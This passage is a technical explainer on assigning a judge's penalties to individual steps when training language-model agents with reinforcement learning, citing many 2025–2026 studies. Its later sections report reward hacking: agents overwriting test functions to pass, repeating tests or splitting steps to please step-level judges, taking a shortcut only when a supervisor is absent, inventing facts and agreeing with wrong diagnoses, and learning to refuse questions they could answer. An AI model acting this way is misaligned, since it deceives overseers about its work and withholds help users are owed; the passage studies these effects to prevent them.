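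The rude but successful attempt now has the same score as the failed one, −1, so training makes every word of it less likely, including the correct diagnosis of the customer's fault. The penalty also changes the scores of the other three attempts. The failed attempt's score rises from −1.73 to −1, so training discourages it less than before, although the attempt itself hasn't changed.

Adding the rewards together loses information. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves that GRPO can't distinguish combinations of rewards with the same total. For example, a success with a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1 totals 0, as does a failure with no penalty.

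GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, so the same advantage has a weaker effect on each token of a long response. An insult in a 1,000-token response gets a tenth of the weight it would get in a 100-token response.

As with whole-episode returns, averaging over many groups concentrates the penalty on the insult, because the insult appears only in bad responses while the greeting also appears in good ones. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that gives each token only the normalised rewards of its own and later steps, but this requires a judge that scores individual steps.

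### How large the penalty is after normalisation

The previous section calculated how large a penalty has to be to change which policy is best. GRPO's normalisation changes what that number does. If only one success in a group is penalised, and successes earn 1 and failures 0, its advantage becomes negative only when

penalty > number of failures / (group size − 1)

In the group above, with one failure among four attempts, a penalty of 0.25 would leave the rude success with an advantage of +0.15, so training would still encourage it. To discourage it, the penalty has to exceed 1/3, or 1 if the other three attempts all failed. A small penalty can therefore work well on easy tasks but still let the agent learn to be rude on difficult ones.

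If all four attempts succeed and one is penalised, the size of the penalty doesn't affect the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The penalised attempt gets −1.73 and each of the others gets +0.58, whether the penalty is 0.01 or 10. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows the same effect with groups of two, where total rewards of 0 and 1 give the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2.

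Lambert notes that advantages become larger when nearly all attempts in a group succeed or nearly all fail. The same happens when the judge flags only one attempt among many. In a group of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, if all attempts are equally successful and one is penalised, that attempt gets an advantage of −7.9 and the others get +0.13 each. A harmless response flagged by mistake gets the same −7.9.

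Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, so that a larger penalty again produces a proportionally lower advantage. With four successes, a penalty of 0.1 on one of them gives it an advantage of −0.075, and a penalty of 1 gives it −0.75. Liu and colleagues tried this when training a small model to call tools in a required format. The model learned to make correct calls about as well as it did with their own remedy, GDPO, but it failed to learn the format.

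GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them. In five runs on the same task, it did better than ordinary GRPO on both correctness and format. However, the rude success and the clean failure still receive the same total. The normalised task rewards are +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73, and the normalised penalties are −1.73, +0.58, +0.58 and +0.58, so the sums are −1.15, +1.15, +1.15 and −1.15.

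The tie is worse if the agent succeeds only when it is rude. Suppose two of three attempts succeed rudely and the third fails politely. A penalty of 1 then brings every total to 0, and GRPO learns nothing from the group. Liu and colleagues use a group with this pattern as an example in which GDPO would give nonzero advantages, but with equal weights, the nonzero values from the success reward and the penalty cancel when added. The designer has to decide whether success or politeness matters more and set the weights accordingly.

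*Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026) builds that decision into the method. It also normalises a main and an additional reward separately, but combines them so that an attempt the main reward disfavours can't rank above one it favours. With task success as the main reward, a rude success would rank below a polite success and above any failure. This protects the agent's ability to do the task. The method would be a poor choice for an offence that should never happen, because an agent that can't yet succeed politely would keep completing the task rudely.

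Normalisation can also make a shaping term much stronger than you would expect from its episode total, because the shaping rewards may add up to very little while varying a lot from step to step. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) reports a case where the software normalised the values of single steps instead of episode totals. The advantages reached sizes of 5 to 9, and training collapsed. Comparison runs with the same penalty and normalisation but no shaping term didn't collapse.

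### Penalties that cancel out

If the judge penalises all four support attempts by 1, the rewards change from 1, 1, 1 and 0 to 0, 0, 0 and −1. The mean falls by 1 and the standard deviation stays the same, so the advantages are still +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. The agent therefore trains exactly as it would have without the judge.

*Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any amount that is the same for every attempt in a group. It also proves that a judge's score doesn't affect the ranking within a group if every attempt gets the same score. The paper's system multiplies another part of the reward by the score instead of adding the score to it, so a constant score changes the size of the differences between attempts but not the order of the attempts.

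They had a practical reason to examine this case. They were training a language model to write reasoning that a second, fixed model would use to solve problems. In one version, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters judged the reasoning. Its prompt contained a detailed scoring guide, but it gave the top score to 573 of 600 logged samples, so its scores gave the training almost no information about which reasoning was better. The resulting system solved 51.5% of coding problems, compared with 52.3% for one trained only on whether the code worked. A system that used a reward model trained to tell good reasoning from subtly flawed versions solved 54.9%.

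For a penalty, this matters most when the penalised behaviour is very common or very rare. If the agent belittles the customer in 95% of attempts, only about 19% of groups of four contain a polite attempt with which the others can be compared. In groups of 64, about 96% do. If the agent belittles the customer in 1% of attempts, about 4% of groups of four contain such an attempt, and the penalty has no effect in the rest.

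If the agent never behaves well on some prompt, a larger group won't help either. Raising the penalty won't help, because the larger amount would cancel out too. Yang and colleagues' ARPO method adds a stored success to a group in which every new attempt has failed. A stored polite attempt might provide the missing contrast in the same way.

### Checking where the penalty went

A designer can check this during training by logging the mean advantage on bad steps and on good ones. Someone has to mark the bad steps in a sample of perhaps 100 flagged episodes, but the marks don't affect training.

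It's important to separate the good steps in flagged episodes from those in clean episodes. In the support example, with whole-episode returns, offending messages average −0.60 and all other messages together average +0.05. That looks like a clear separation, but the algorithm hasn't distinguished the offence from anything else in the same conversation:

| Method | Offending messages | Other messages in the same episodes | Messages in clean episodes |
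| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole return, fixed baseline | −0.60 | −0.60 | +0.40 |
| Critic's input shows the offence, λ = 0.95 | −0.60 | −0.28 | +0.23 |
| Critic's input shows the offence, λ = 0 | −0.60 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Critic's input hides the offence, λ = 0.95 | −0.54 | −0.54 | +0.36 |
| Critic's input hides the offence, λ = 0 | 0 | −0.15 | +0.08 |

If the first two columns are equal, the critic isn't helping to locate the offence. The designer can then plot the critic's predictions around the marked steps. The predictions should fall at the offence and stay low until the penalty arrives. If they never fall, the critic either lacks the input it needs to predict the penalty or hasn't yet learned to use it.

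With GRPO in its usual form, the first two columns are always equal within an episode, so the gap between them is uninformative. The share of groups in which the judge's verdicts differ is more useful to log, because the penalty has no effect in the other groups. The mean advantage on offending steps is useful under either algorithm. If it stays above zero, the task reward is outweighing the penalty and the agent is still learning the unwanted behaviour.

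## Aiming the penalty at particular steps

If the judge identifies the offending message, the learning algorithm can avoid much of this averaging. In the support example, the judge would flag message 3 as belittling the customer, and training would penalise only that message. To do this, the designer prompts the judge for the numbers of the wrong steps, as in the prompt shown earlier, and applies the penalty to the tokens of those steps.

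*SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, scores every step but averages the scores into one reward for the whole episode. GRPO therefore gives every step the same advantage, as it would if the whole episode had received a single score. Scoring the steps may still make the overall reward more accurate, but it doesn't direct the penalty at the steps that scored badly.

### How CAPO penalises a wrong step

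Xie, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CAPO*, trained small language models on maths problems and had a much larger model look for mistakes in their reasoning. CAPO (credit assignment policy optimisation) works like this:

1. The agent writes 16 responses to a problem. A program splits each response into numbered steps.
2. The judge reads a response next to a reference solution and decides whether the response is correct. If it isn't, the judge lists the numbers of the wrong steps.
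3. The judge does this four times per response, with some randomness in its answers, and a voting rule settles which steps count as wrong.
4. Every token gets a reward of 2 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Tokens in a wrong step then lose 1.
5. The algorithm subtracts the average reward of all tokens in the group and divides by their standard deviation.

The prompt tells the judge to check each step independently and not to mark a step wrong merely because it uses an earlier wrong result. Without this instruction, a judge can easily blame the wrong step. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that later steps can look worse than the original mistake because they build on it.

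Requiring more critiques to agree before flagging a step reduces false alarms but misses more mistakes. Suppose each of four critiques catches 80% of real mistakes and wrongly flags 10% of harmless steps, with independent errors. If all four have to agree, the vote wrongly flags only 0.01% of harmless steps but catches only 41% of mistakes. If two votes are enough, it catches 97% of mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of harmless steps. Four critiques from the same model will share some errors, so the real improvement over a single critique is smaller.

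In the support example, suppose three of four attempts succeed, all messages are equally long, and the only insult is in message 3 of one successful attempt. That message gets an advantage of −0.52, while the rest of the conversation gets +0.64. Under GRPO's whole-response penalty, every word of the conversation gets −1.

If the rude attempt is the only success, however, the insult gets +0.68, because its reward of 1 is still well above the group's average of 0.45. Training therefore makes the insult more likely, and the penalty would have to exceed about 1.58 to prevent this. Xie and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty below the reward for a right answer. That makes sense for mistakes in a proof, but it may be too lenient for conduct that the designer wants to remove.

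### What CAPO gained

The table gives average accuracy on six benchmarks for the two smallest models and on seven for the others. The whole-response judge supplements the check of the final answer with one verdict on the entire response.

| Model | Final answer only (GRPO) | Whole-response judge (GRPO) | CAPO, one critique | CAPO, all four agree | CAPO, two of four agree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
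| Llama 3, 1B | 15.9% | 15.5% | 16.9% | 18.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 31.3% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 32.3% | 32.0% |
| Llama 3, 3B | 28.6% | 28.5% | 28.6% | 29.4% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 34.5% | 34.5% | 36.8% | 36.3% | 37.0% |

CAPO with voting beat the whole-response judge on all four models, by 0.9 to 3.3 points. It had essentially no advantage on two of them when it used a single critique, so some of the benefit depends on the extra judging. More than half of the largest gain, which was on the smallest Llama model, came from one multiple-choice science test.

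Xie and colleagues also varied the penalty on the 1.5B Qwen model while keeping the reward for a right answer at 2. Average accuracy on the three maths benchmarks was 29.3% with a penalty of 0.1, 30.2% with 1, 29.5% with 2 and 26.2% with 5. With a penalty of 5, the model learned to write long responses full of simple, correct steps, and its average reward per token rose while its accuracy fell.

Most judges of unwanted behaviour have no reference solution to compare against. In CAPO, the 7B model did about equally well whether or not the judge was given one. A smaller judge may depend on a reference much more. *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested a 4B judge on complete maths solutions. The average of its rates of passing wrong solutions and failing right ones was 17.8% with the correct reference and 39.2% without it.

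### Turning a series of scores into blame

A judge can also score the work so far after every step, instead of marking steps right or wrong. Xiang and colleagues used such scores to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on maths problems that it had failed to solve in 64 attempts. The judge, a copy of the same model, rated progress towards a reference solution on a scale from 0 to 1.

The scores need centring, which means subtracting some reference value so that steps can receive negative as well as positive advantages. Xiang and colleagues compared three choices. Here s(t) is the score after step t, and s(T) is the score after the last step:

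- **Previous score:** a step gets s(t) − s(t−1). The first step has no predecessor, so it gets s(1) − s(T).
- **Final score:** a step gets s(t) − s(T), except the last step, which gets s(T).
- **Group average:** a step gets s(t) minus the average score in the group of attempts.

Suppose a group contains two responses of three steps each. Response A starts well, makes a mistake at step 2 and never recovers, so its scores are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25. Response B improves throughout, with scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The group average is 0.5.

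| Subtracted value | A, step 1 | A, step 2 (mistake) | A, step 3 | B, step 1 | B, step 2 | B, step 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous score | +0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.75 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Final score | +0.50 | 0 | +0.25 | −0.75 | −0.50 | +1.00 |
| Group average | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | +0.50 |

Subtracting the previous score puts all of A's penalty on the mistake. Subtracting the group average penalises step 3 as much as the mistake, although step 3 did no further damage. Subtracting the final score gives the mistake no penalty and even rewards the step after it.

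The formula that handled response A best wrongly penalises the first step of response B, giving it an advantage of −0.75 because the response later improved. If two first steps have the same score, the one that leads to the better ending gets the lower advantage, and more data won't correct that. A designer could avoid this by giving every attempt the same starting score, s(0), and using s(1) − s(0) as the first step's advantage.

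All three choices gave broadly similar results on held-out problems. Perhaps the step scores were too noisy for the choice to matter, since Xiang and colleagues found them noisier than scores for whole responses.

### Step-level against whole-episode feedback

Xiang and colleagues also trained a version in which the judge model scored only the whole response. This version and the step-level one used the same starting model, problems and judge, and trained for 230 updates on the judge's scores and then 500 on whether answers were correct. The whole-response version finished 1 to 2 points ahead on three of four benchmarks and 1.7 points behind on the fourth. However, only the whole-response version normalised its rewards within each group, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scoring steps.

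Step-level feedback did much better in a medical setting. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained agents that search for evidence before answering medical questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged the agents on 15 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether they assessed the evidence they found. In the step-level version, the judge applied only the criteria relevant to each step, and the algorithm compared steps taken in similar situations. Each step's advantage was the usual advantage for the final answer plus 0.05 times the advantage from the judge's feedback.

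The table gives average accuracy on seven medical benchmarks. Some runs started from a model that had first learned to imitate successful examples (supervised fine-tuning).

| Starting model | Final answer only | With episode-level feedback | With step-level feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.0% | 41.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuned | 46.0% | 43.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.5% | 56.8% | 61.2% |
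| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 57.4% | 57.1% | 59.5% |

The runs in each row started from the same model and used the same training recipe of 300 updates with eight attempts per question. Step-level feedback helped in every row. Episode-level feedback added half a point at most, and it lowered accuracy in both fine-tuned models.

Episode-level feedback did change the behaviour it targeted, though. On the 4B model, the average score across the five groups of criteria was 35.1% before training, 42.2% with episode-level feedback and 50.7% with step-level feedback. A designer who wants to change behaviour rather than raise accuracy could therefore get nearly half of the improvement from episode-level feedback alone.

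The step-level version differed from the episode-level one in both which steps received each reward and which steps the algorithm compared. Zhang and colleagues tested these changes separately. Comparing similar steps while still giving each one the whole episode's reward helped only a little. The large gain came when each step also received its own reward. Under episode-level feedback, an early search was rewarded or penalised largely for how the agent later used the evidence, which the search didn't determine.

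*Beyond Generation and Accuracy* (Dong, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adapted CAPO for a model that solves geometry problems by drawing extra lines on the diagram. It compared two reinforcement learning runs from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, one with step-level credit and one without. Training used 9,000 problems, with eight attempts at each.

| Measure, on 600 problems | Starting checkpoint | Without step-level credit | With step-level credit |
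| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct final answer | 51.6% | 60.3% | 62.6% |
| No errors found in the reasoning | 35.2% | 46.3% | 66.3% |
| Quality of the added drawing | 73.2% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

The gain of about 14 problems in final answers could easily be chance, but the gain of 120 problems in error-free reasoning is much more convincing. The drawings didn't improve, which is unsurprising because step-level credit applied only to the text.

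This comparison still can't show that aiming the penalty caused the gain. The run without step-level credit learned only from final answers, so the other run had extra information about mistakes as well as a better-aimed penalty. Separating the two effects would have required a third run that used the same step verdicts but spread the total penalty evenly over each response. Gemini models also supplied the step verdicts and graded the reasoning afterwards, so some of the gain may reflect Gemini's particular criteria for errors.

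### Costs, and penalties on the wrong step

CAPO's judge covers all the steps of a response in one call, but four critiques of each of 16 responses still require 64 calls per problem. Scoring the work so far after each step takes more compute. A 20-step episode needs 20 calls, and if the judge rereads the episode from the beginning each time, it reads about ten times as much text as it would for one verdict.

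The judgement itself is also harder. *FALAT* (2026) tested whether language models could find the step that had caused an agent to fail. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model working alone, named the exact step in 38.8% of one set of transcripts and 18.9% of a harder set. *FALAT*'s own method, which traces how steps depend on each other, reached 46.0% and 29.1%. Newer models may do better. An insult should also be easier to find than the cause of a failure, because the judge can recognise an insult without working out its consequences. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the cause of a failure as the earliest step whose error ultimately makes the system fail.

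Some faults are spread over several steps. In an example from *DeFA* (2026), one agent retrieves a table of film rankings at step 12, another uses it to compare two rankings at step 16, and step 19 gives the resulting count. *DeFA* checks whether each suspect step had a correct alternative that would have turned failure into success. If several steps pass this test, a language model picks the one that explains the failure most directly. In this example, it picked step 16.

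Picking one step is useful for debugging but can be a poor basis for a penalty. Suppose a support agent looks up a customer's address at message 2 and includes it in a public reply at message 6. Looking up the address may be proper, so the penalty belongs on message 6. Now suppose the agent reveals a surname in one public reply and a street in another, and the two together identify the customer. Neither reply is an offence alone, and changing either would have prevented the harm. The designer could penalise both replies, or the whole episode, and rely on averaging over many episodes to isolate the combination.

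### Rewards for the look of progress

Step-level rewards give the agent new ways to exploit the judge. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) gives the example of a programming agent whose judge looks for repeated attempts to fix a problem and test the result. The agent can satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without fixing anything. Its remedy is a separate check by ordinary code, which gives a tool call −1 for patterns such as repetition and 0 otherwise, so the agent can't gain positive reward from it.

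*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a similar failure in a model trained to write critiques. The model repeated identical critiques, which raised its process reward while its outcome reward fell.

The agent can also manipulate the division into steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports models that split simple operations into many tiny steps to increase the share that the judge marked correct. Under another formula, models put the whole solution into a single step, because one correct step out of one earned a perfect score. *SeekJudge* averages its step scores so that longer episodes don't earn more, but averaging lets an agent dilute a bad step. One offence in five messages is 20% of the episode, and adding five pleasantries reduces it to 10%. Subtracting a fixed amount for each offence avoids this.

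Steps can disappear for other reasons too. Xiang and colleagues split responses at a heading marker that appeared in 98.3% of the original model's responses. After step-level training, many responses had one marker or none, which left the judge with few separate steps to score. They attribute this mainly to a rule that gave overlong responses no reward, because a similar model trained without the rule kept using the markers. A designer should therefore log how many steps each episode has, and preferably define steps by something the agent can't easily change, such as a message or a tool call.

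### When the agent never tries the safe course

Aiming the penalty more precisely can't help if the agent never does anything better. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on text versions of small grid games. In two games, they compared GRPO with GiGPO, which adds step-level credit by comparing actions taken from the same situation in different attempts. The rewards came from the games, not from a judge.

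In one game, the agent has to reach a goal on an island without stepping into the water, and it loses a point for every step. The smaller models seemed to mistake water for the goal. Stepping into the water ended the episode and lost fewer points than wandering about, so training reinforced it. GiGPO led to the same behaviour as GRPO. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that the models hadn't tried the safe route, so finer credit assignment couldn't reinforce it.

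The other game has a shortcut that loses the agent points only while a supervisor is present. Agents learned to take it under both methods, and prompts that encouraged exploration only delayed this. This game is weaker evidence about credit assignment. The shortcut earns more reward whenever the supervisor is away, so even perfect credit assignment would have led agents to take it then.

A judge's penalty can fail in the same way, depending on how the algorithm compares steps. If every support attempt has an insult in its third message, comparing only the third messages gives each one an advantage of zero. CAPO compares all tokens in the group, so the penalty doesn't cancel. If all the attempts succeed and have five equally long messages, the insults get an advantage of −2 and the other messages get +0.5. That makes the insult less likely, but the probability may move to a different insult,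 so the agent still needs the stored polite attempts suggested earlier.

### When a whole-episode penalty is enough

Penalising the whole episode is usually enough if episodes are short and plentiful, the agent sometimes avoids the offence, and its harmless steps also occur in episodes without it. The offending step then receives a higher average penalty than the harmless ones, so the agent can learn to avoid it without the judge having to locate it.

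A whole-episode penalty is also safer when the judge detects that something went wrong but often blames the wrong step. Suppose the agent usually apologises after an insult, and the judge blames the apology in 70% of cases and the insult in 30%. If the blamed message receives a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.7 for the apology and 0.3 for the insult. If the judge wouldn't blame a reply that carried on without apologising, the agent would learn to stop apologising faster than it learned to stop insulting people. More data wouldn't correct this. A whole-episode penalty avoids the problem because it doesn't discourage apologising in particular.

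The designer can check for this by comparing the judge's choices with the hand-marked sample of flagged episodes described earlier. Errors concentrated on one kind of step will change the agent's behaviour, while those scattered over many kinds mostly add noise.

Step-level penalties are most useful in long episodes where most of the work is good and the unwanted action is easy to recognise, such as one destructive command in a 64-turn programming task. A single verdict on such an episode may also be unreliable, because *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) found that language models became much worse at comparing attempts longer than 32,000 tokens. The designer can also combine the two methods by penalising a single step when several critiques agree on it, and the whole episode when they agree only that something went wrong.

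## What the judge's errors do to the trained agent

A well-aimed penalty still does harm when the judge is wrong about what happened. The amount of harm depends on how many mistakes the judge makes and whether they follow a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards for language models, mostly in maths and coding. Gupta and Joshi call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response was actually right or wrong, and systematic if it also depends on some other property of the response, such as its format. The agent can influence systematic errors by learning to produce or avoid that property, but it can't influence random errors this way.

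### Random errors shrink the penalty

Random errors multiply the penalty's average effect by the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, as in the break-even formula for the cat game. Gupta and Joshi call this difference J. If a judge misses 20% of a support agent's insults and wrongly flags 10% of its harmless episodes, J is 0.7. If J is negative, training encourages the offence. A larger penalty can make up for a small positive J, but not for the noise that the errors add.

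Language models can tolerate a lot of this noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions while training a Qwen model on maths. The share of test problems it solved still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But a Llama model collapsed when the rewards were flipped for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4 and learning should in theory only have slowed. Rad and colleagues found that accepting wrong programs did somewhat more harm than rejecting correct ones at the same J.

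Systematic errors can be much worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted one recognisable kind of wrong answer. According to Gupta and Joshi, the trained model was right 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% with an accurate checker. When the checker accepted only half of these wrong answers, training was almost normal. An agent may therefore learn to avoid the judge's penalties without giving up the unwanted behaviour.

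### Penalising or dropping flagged responses

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared random and systematic errors on the same task. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, to solve programming problems. A solution that passed the tests earned a reward of 3, and code that compiled earned another 0.5. The prompt named the function that would run the tests, so the agent could define its own function with that name, overwrite the tests and collect the reward for a wrong solution.

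The researchers published a first version of the experiment in December 2025, with three 200-step runs per condition. The untrained model almost never used the loophole. After training with nothing to discourage the loophole, the agent used it in 79% of evaluation responses. In another 14%, it overwrote the tests even though its solution was correct.

One experiment compared penalising each response the judge flagged with screening, which drops flagged responses from the update so that they neither raise nor lower any probability. When the labels were perfect, the exploit rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Both kinds of agent solved at least as many problems as an agent trained without the loophole.

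The researchers then flipped some labels at random. Penalties still stopped the exploit more reliably than screening did, but at the same accuracy, screening preserved about 2.3 percentage points more coding performance. A false alarm wastes a response under either method, but a penalty also discourages whatever the response contained.

The judge in this first version, Claude Haiku 4.5, was only about 50% accurate during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of exploits. Its penalties still gave some protection, while screening with the same judge failed in two of three runs. If exploits are rare, 50% accuracy means that the judge flags about half of honest responses. With a catch rate of 90%, J (the catch rate minus the false-positive rate) is then about 0.4, so exploiting the loophole is still penalised more on average than honest work.

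With this protection, the agents learned less about programming. The researchers attribute this to GRPO assigning a single advantage to each response, so that a penalty for one part also applies to the acceptable code around it. They suggest that penalising individual tokens might reduce the problem.

### Longer training and more runs

The 2026 paper changed several of these conclusions. This time, Wong and colleagues trained for 400 steps and repeated each condition ten times. They counted a run as a failure if exploits outnumbered correct solutions or if the agent's answers became mostly useless. With a penalty from a larger judge, Qwen3 235B, most runs failed, and the agents were only slightly better at programming than the untrained model.

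Screening failed in four of ten runs even with perfect labels. The labels counted a response as an exploit only if it overwrote the tests and its solution was wrong. Screening therefore kept responses that overwrote the tests but solved the problem correctly, and training made overwriting more common. Dropping the exploits also gave the agent no direct reason to avoid them.

The table gives the average reward for exploiting the loophole and for an honest attempt when the penalty is 3. The agent solved about 20% of the problems at first and about 35% when exploits began to spread.

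| Judge | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Exploit | Honest attempt, 20% solved | Honest attempt, 35% solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect labels | 100% | 0% | 0.50 | 1.10 | 1.55 |
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3 235B, before training | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.00 | 1.45 |

Qwen3 235B missed a third of exploits in the test before training, so the penalty was too small from the start. But its misses can't be the whole explanation, because the judge with 70% accuracy and random errors did at least as well at both suppressing the exploit and preserving coding performance, despite a lower J (0.40 against 0.64) and worse averages in the table.

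The main difference between the judge's errors and random errors is that training can make the judge's errors more common. In the first three runs with Qwen3 235B as the judge, its accuracy fell by 43%. Testing a judge before training doesn't predict such a fall. GLM 5.1, a more capable judge, had nearly the same accuracy as Qwen3 235B in that test (85.2% against 85.7%), but agents trained with GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained with Qwen3 235B.

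Larger penalties and lower thresholds for flagging a response suppressed the exploit more often. Small or infrequent penalties didn't suppress it at all. But penalties could also be too large. When the penalty was proportional to a probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs ended with the agent returning only wrong answers.

Easier problems also made the exploit less likely to take over, probably because agents then got more reward for solving them honestly. Without any judge, the exploit took over in all ten runs on the standard problems but in only six of ten on an easier set.

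Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to two other tasks by using a more capable judge, a lower threshold and easier problems. In medical conversations, the agent had learned to agree with patients' mistaken diagnoses. The improved judge reduced this by 23.2 percentage points without harming the agent's medical accuracy. In a biography task whose reward favoured detail, the agent had learned to invent facts. The improved judge reduced the share of biographies full of invented facts by 86.2 percentage points, while the original judge had no effect. The new biographies were still less accurate than those written when the reward didn't favour detail. Wikipedia supported 32% of their claims, compared with 49% when the reward didn't favour detail and 11% when it did but there was no judge.

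### A few false alarms can cost a whole category

Systematic false alarms can make an agent give up something useful. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two models with seven and eight billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one earned 0, and "I don't know" earned 0.5. Across 814 runs, they graded answers with answer keys, several language model judges, and artificial judges whose errors they set by hand.

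One judge, Qwen3.5-9B, was so lenient at its default threshold that the agents learned to answer every question. The researchers therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35% of the untrained agent's answers. Of the 750 training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama 3.1 8B answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of those answers. For example, the judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% probability of being right, and the threshold was above 98%.

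Before training, Llama knew 187 capitals of former states. Afterwards, it refused to name 98% of them, although none of the test questions had appeared in training. It still answered nearly all questions about present-day capitals. Llama hadn't forgotten the capitals it refused to name, because it named 94% of them correctly when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

To test the cause, they copied another judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on the 12 correct answers:

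| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Known former-state capitals that Llama refused | Known former-state capitals that Qwen refused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The 31% in the first row shows that strictness had some effect even without these rejections. With a more lenient set of verdicts, changing the same 12 answers raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%.

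The agents also amplified differences in how often the judges rejected correct answers. One judge rejected 84% of Llama's correct answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day states. Llama learned to refuse 89% of questions about former states but only 5% of those about present-day states. When a judge wrongly accepted an answer, it mostly affected the agent's answer to that question alone. Refusals spread further because an agent can easily recognise a new question of the same kind, whereas a wrong answer to one question is little use for another.

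The problem wasn't visible in the total number of refusals, because agents trained with the judges refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, against 26.6 for agents trained with equally strict random rejections. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges rejected the same answers.

When a judge's feedback is used as a penalty, false alarms about one kind of harmless episode could teach the agent to avoid that kind altogether. If a judge often mistakes a refused refund for rudeness, a support agent might start granting every refund. Yue and Vance haven't shown this effect for longer tasks. In a further test on another task, the judges' rejections didn't concentrate on particular categories, so the question remains open.

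### Rising scores without better answers

Some judges score responses against a rubric, a weighted checklist written for each question. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A panel of three frontier models, which had no role in training, then checked the responses against the same rubrics.

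With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score rose sharply while the panel's score levelled off. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. On medical questions, the share of these that all three panel models rejected grew from 39% to 65% with GPT-4o-mini, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. Before training, GPT-4o-mini had agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria and GPT-OSS-120B on 92.1%, a difference that doesn't look large enough to matter so much. The researchers ran each condition only once, but wrong credits also grew when GPT-4o-mini judged two larger Qwen models.

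A more accurate judge doesn't correct a poor rubric. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the agent trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained model on 85.8% of medical questions, but without them it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less factually accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, and only about 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Penalties for bad answers would have to come from that 9%.

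*MetaRubric* (2026) found that scores from three stronger judges fell while the training reward rose. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), trained agents scored 17.7 points higher on rubric coverage but 8.2 points lower on physician criteria. With a different evaluation judge, the gain was 5.5 points and the loss was 28.1, so the directions of the changes are more certain than their sizes.

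Gains sometimes remain when a judge that wasn't used in training scores the agent. The agent in *Autorubric* (2026) improved by 0.039 according to its training judge and by 0.023 according to an independent one, on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), agents trained with a rubric scored higher than those trained without it, even according to judges that weren't used in training, but the average advantage was only about 0.01 on the same scale.

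### Safeguards during training

A second judge can detect many of these problems if the designer doesn't use its scores in the reward. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger model from a different family score the same responses every 20 steps. A constant gap between their scores means little, because one judge may be stricter. It is a warning sign if the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's fall. When the judge's feedback is used as a penalty, the equivalent sign is that the training judge flags fewer episodes while the second judge flags more.

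The second judge may also share the first one's weaknesses. Wong and colleagues gave responses from the runs with Qwen3 235B to three judges not used in training. These judges' accuracy fell by 30% to 34%, compared with 43% for Qwen3 235B.

Combining several judges in the reward has the same limitation. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) found that averaging the judges' scores was no better than using the best single judge. Giving confident judges more weight and dropping responses on which the judges disagreed beat each individual judge, but disagreement can't reveal an error that all the judges make.

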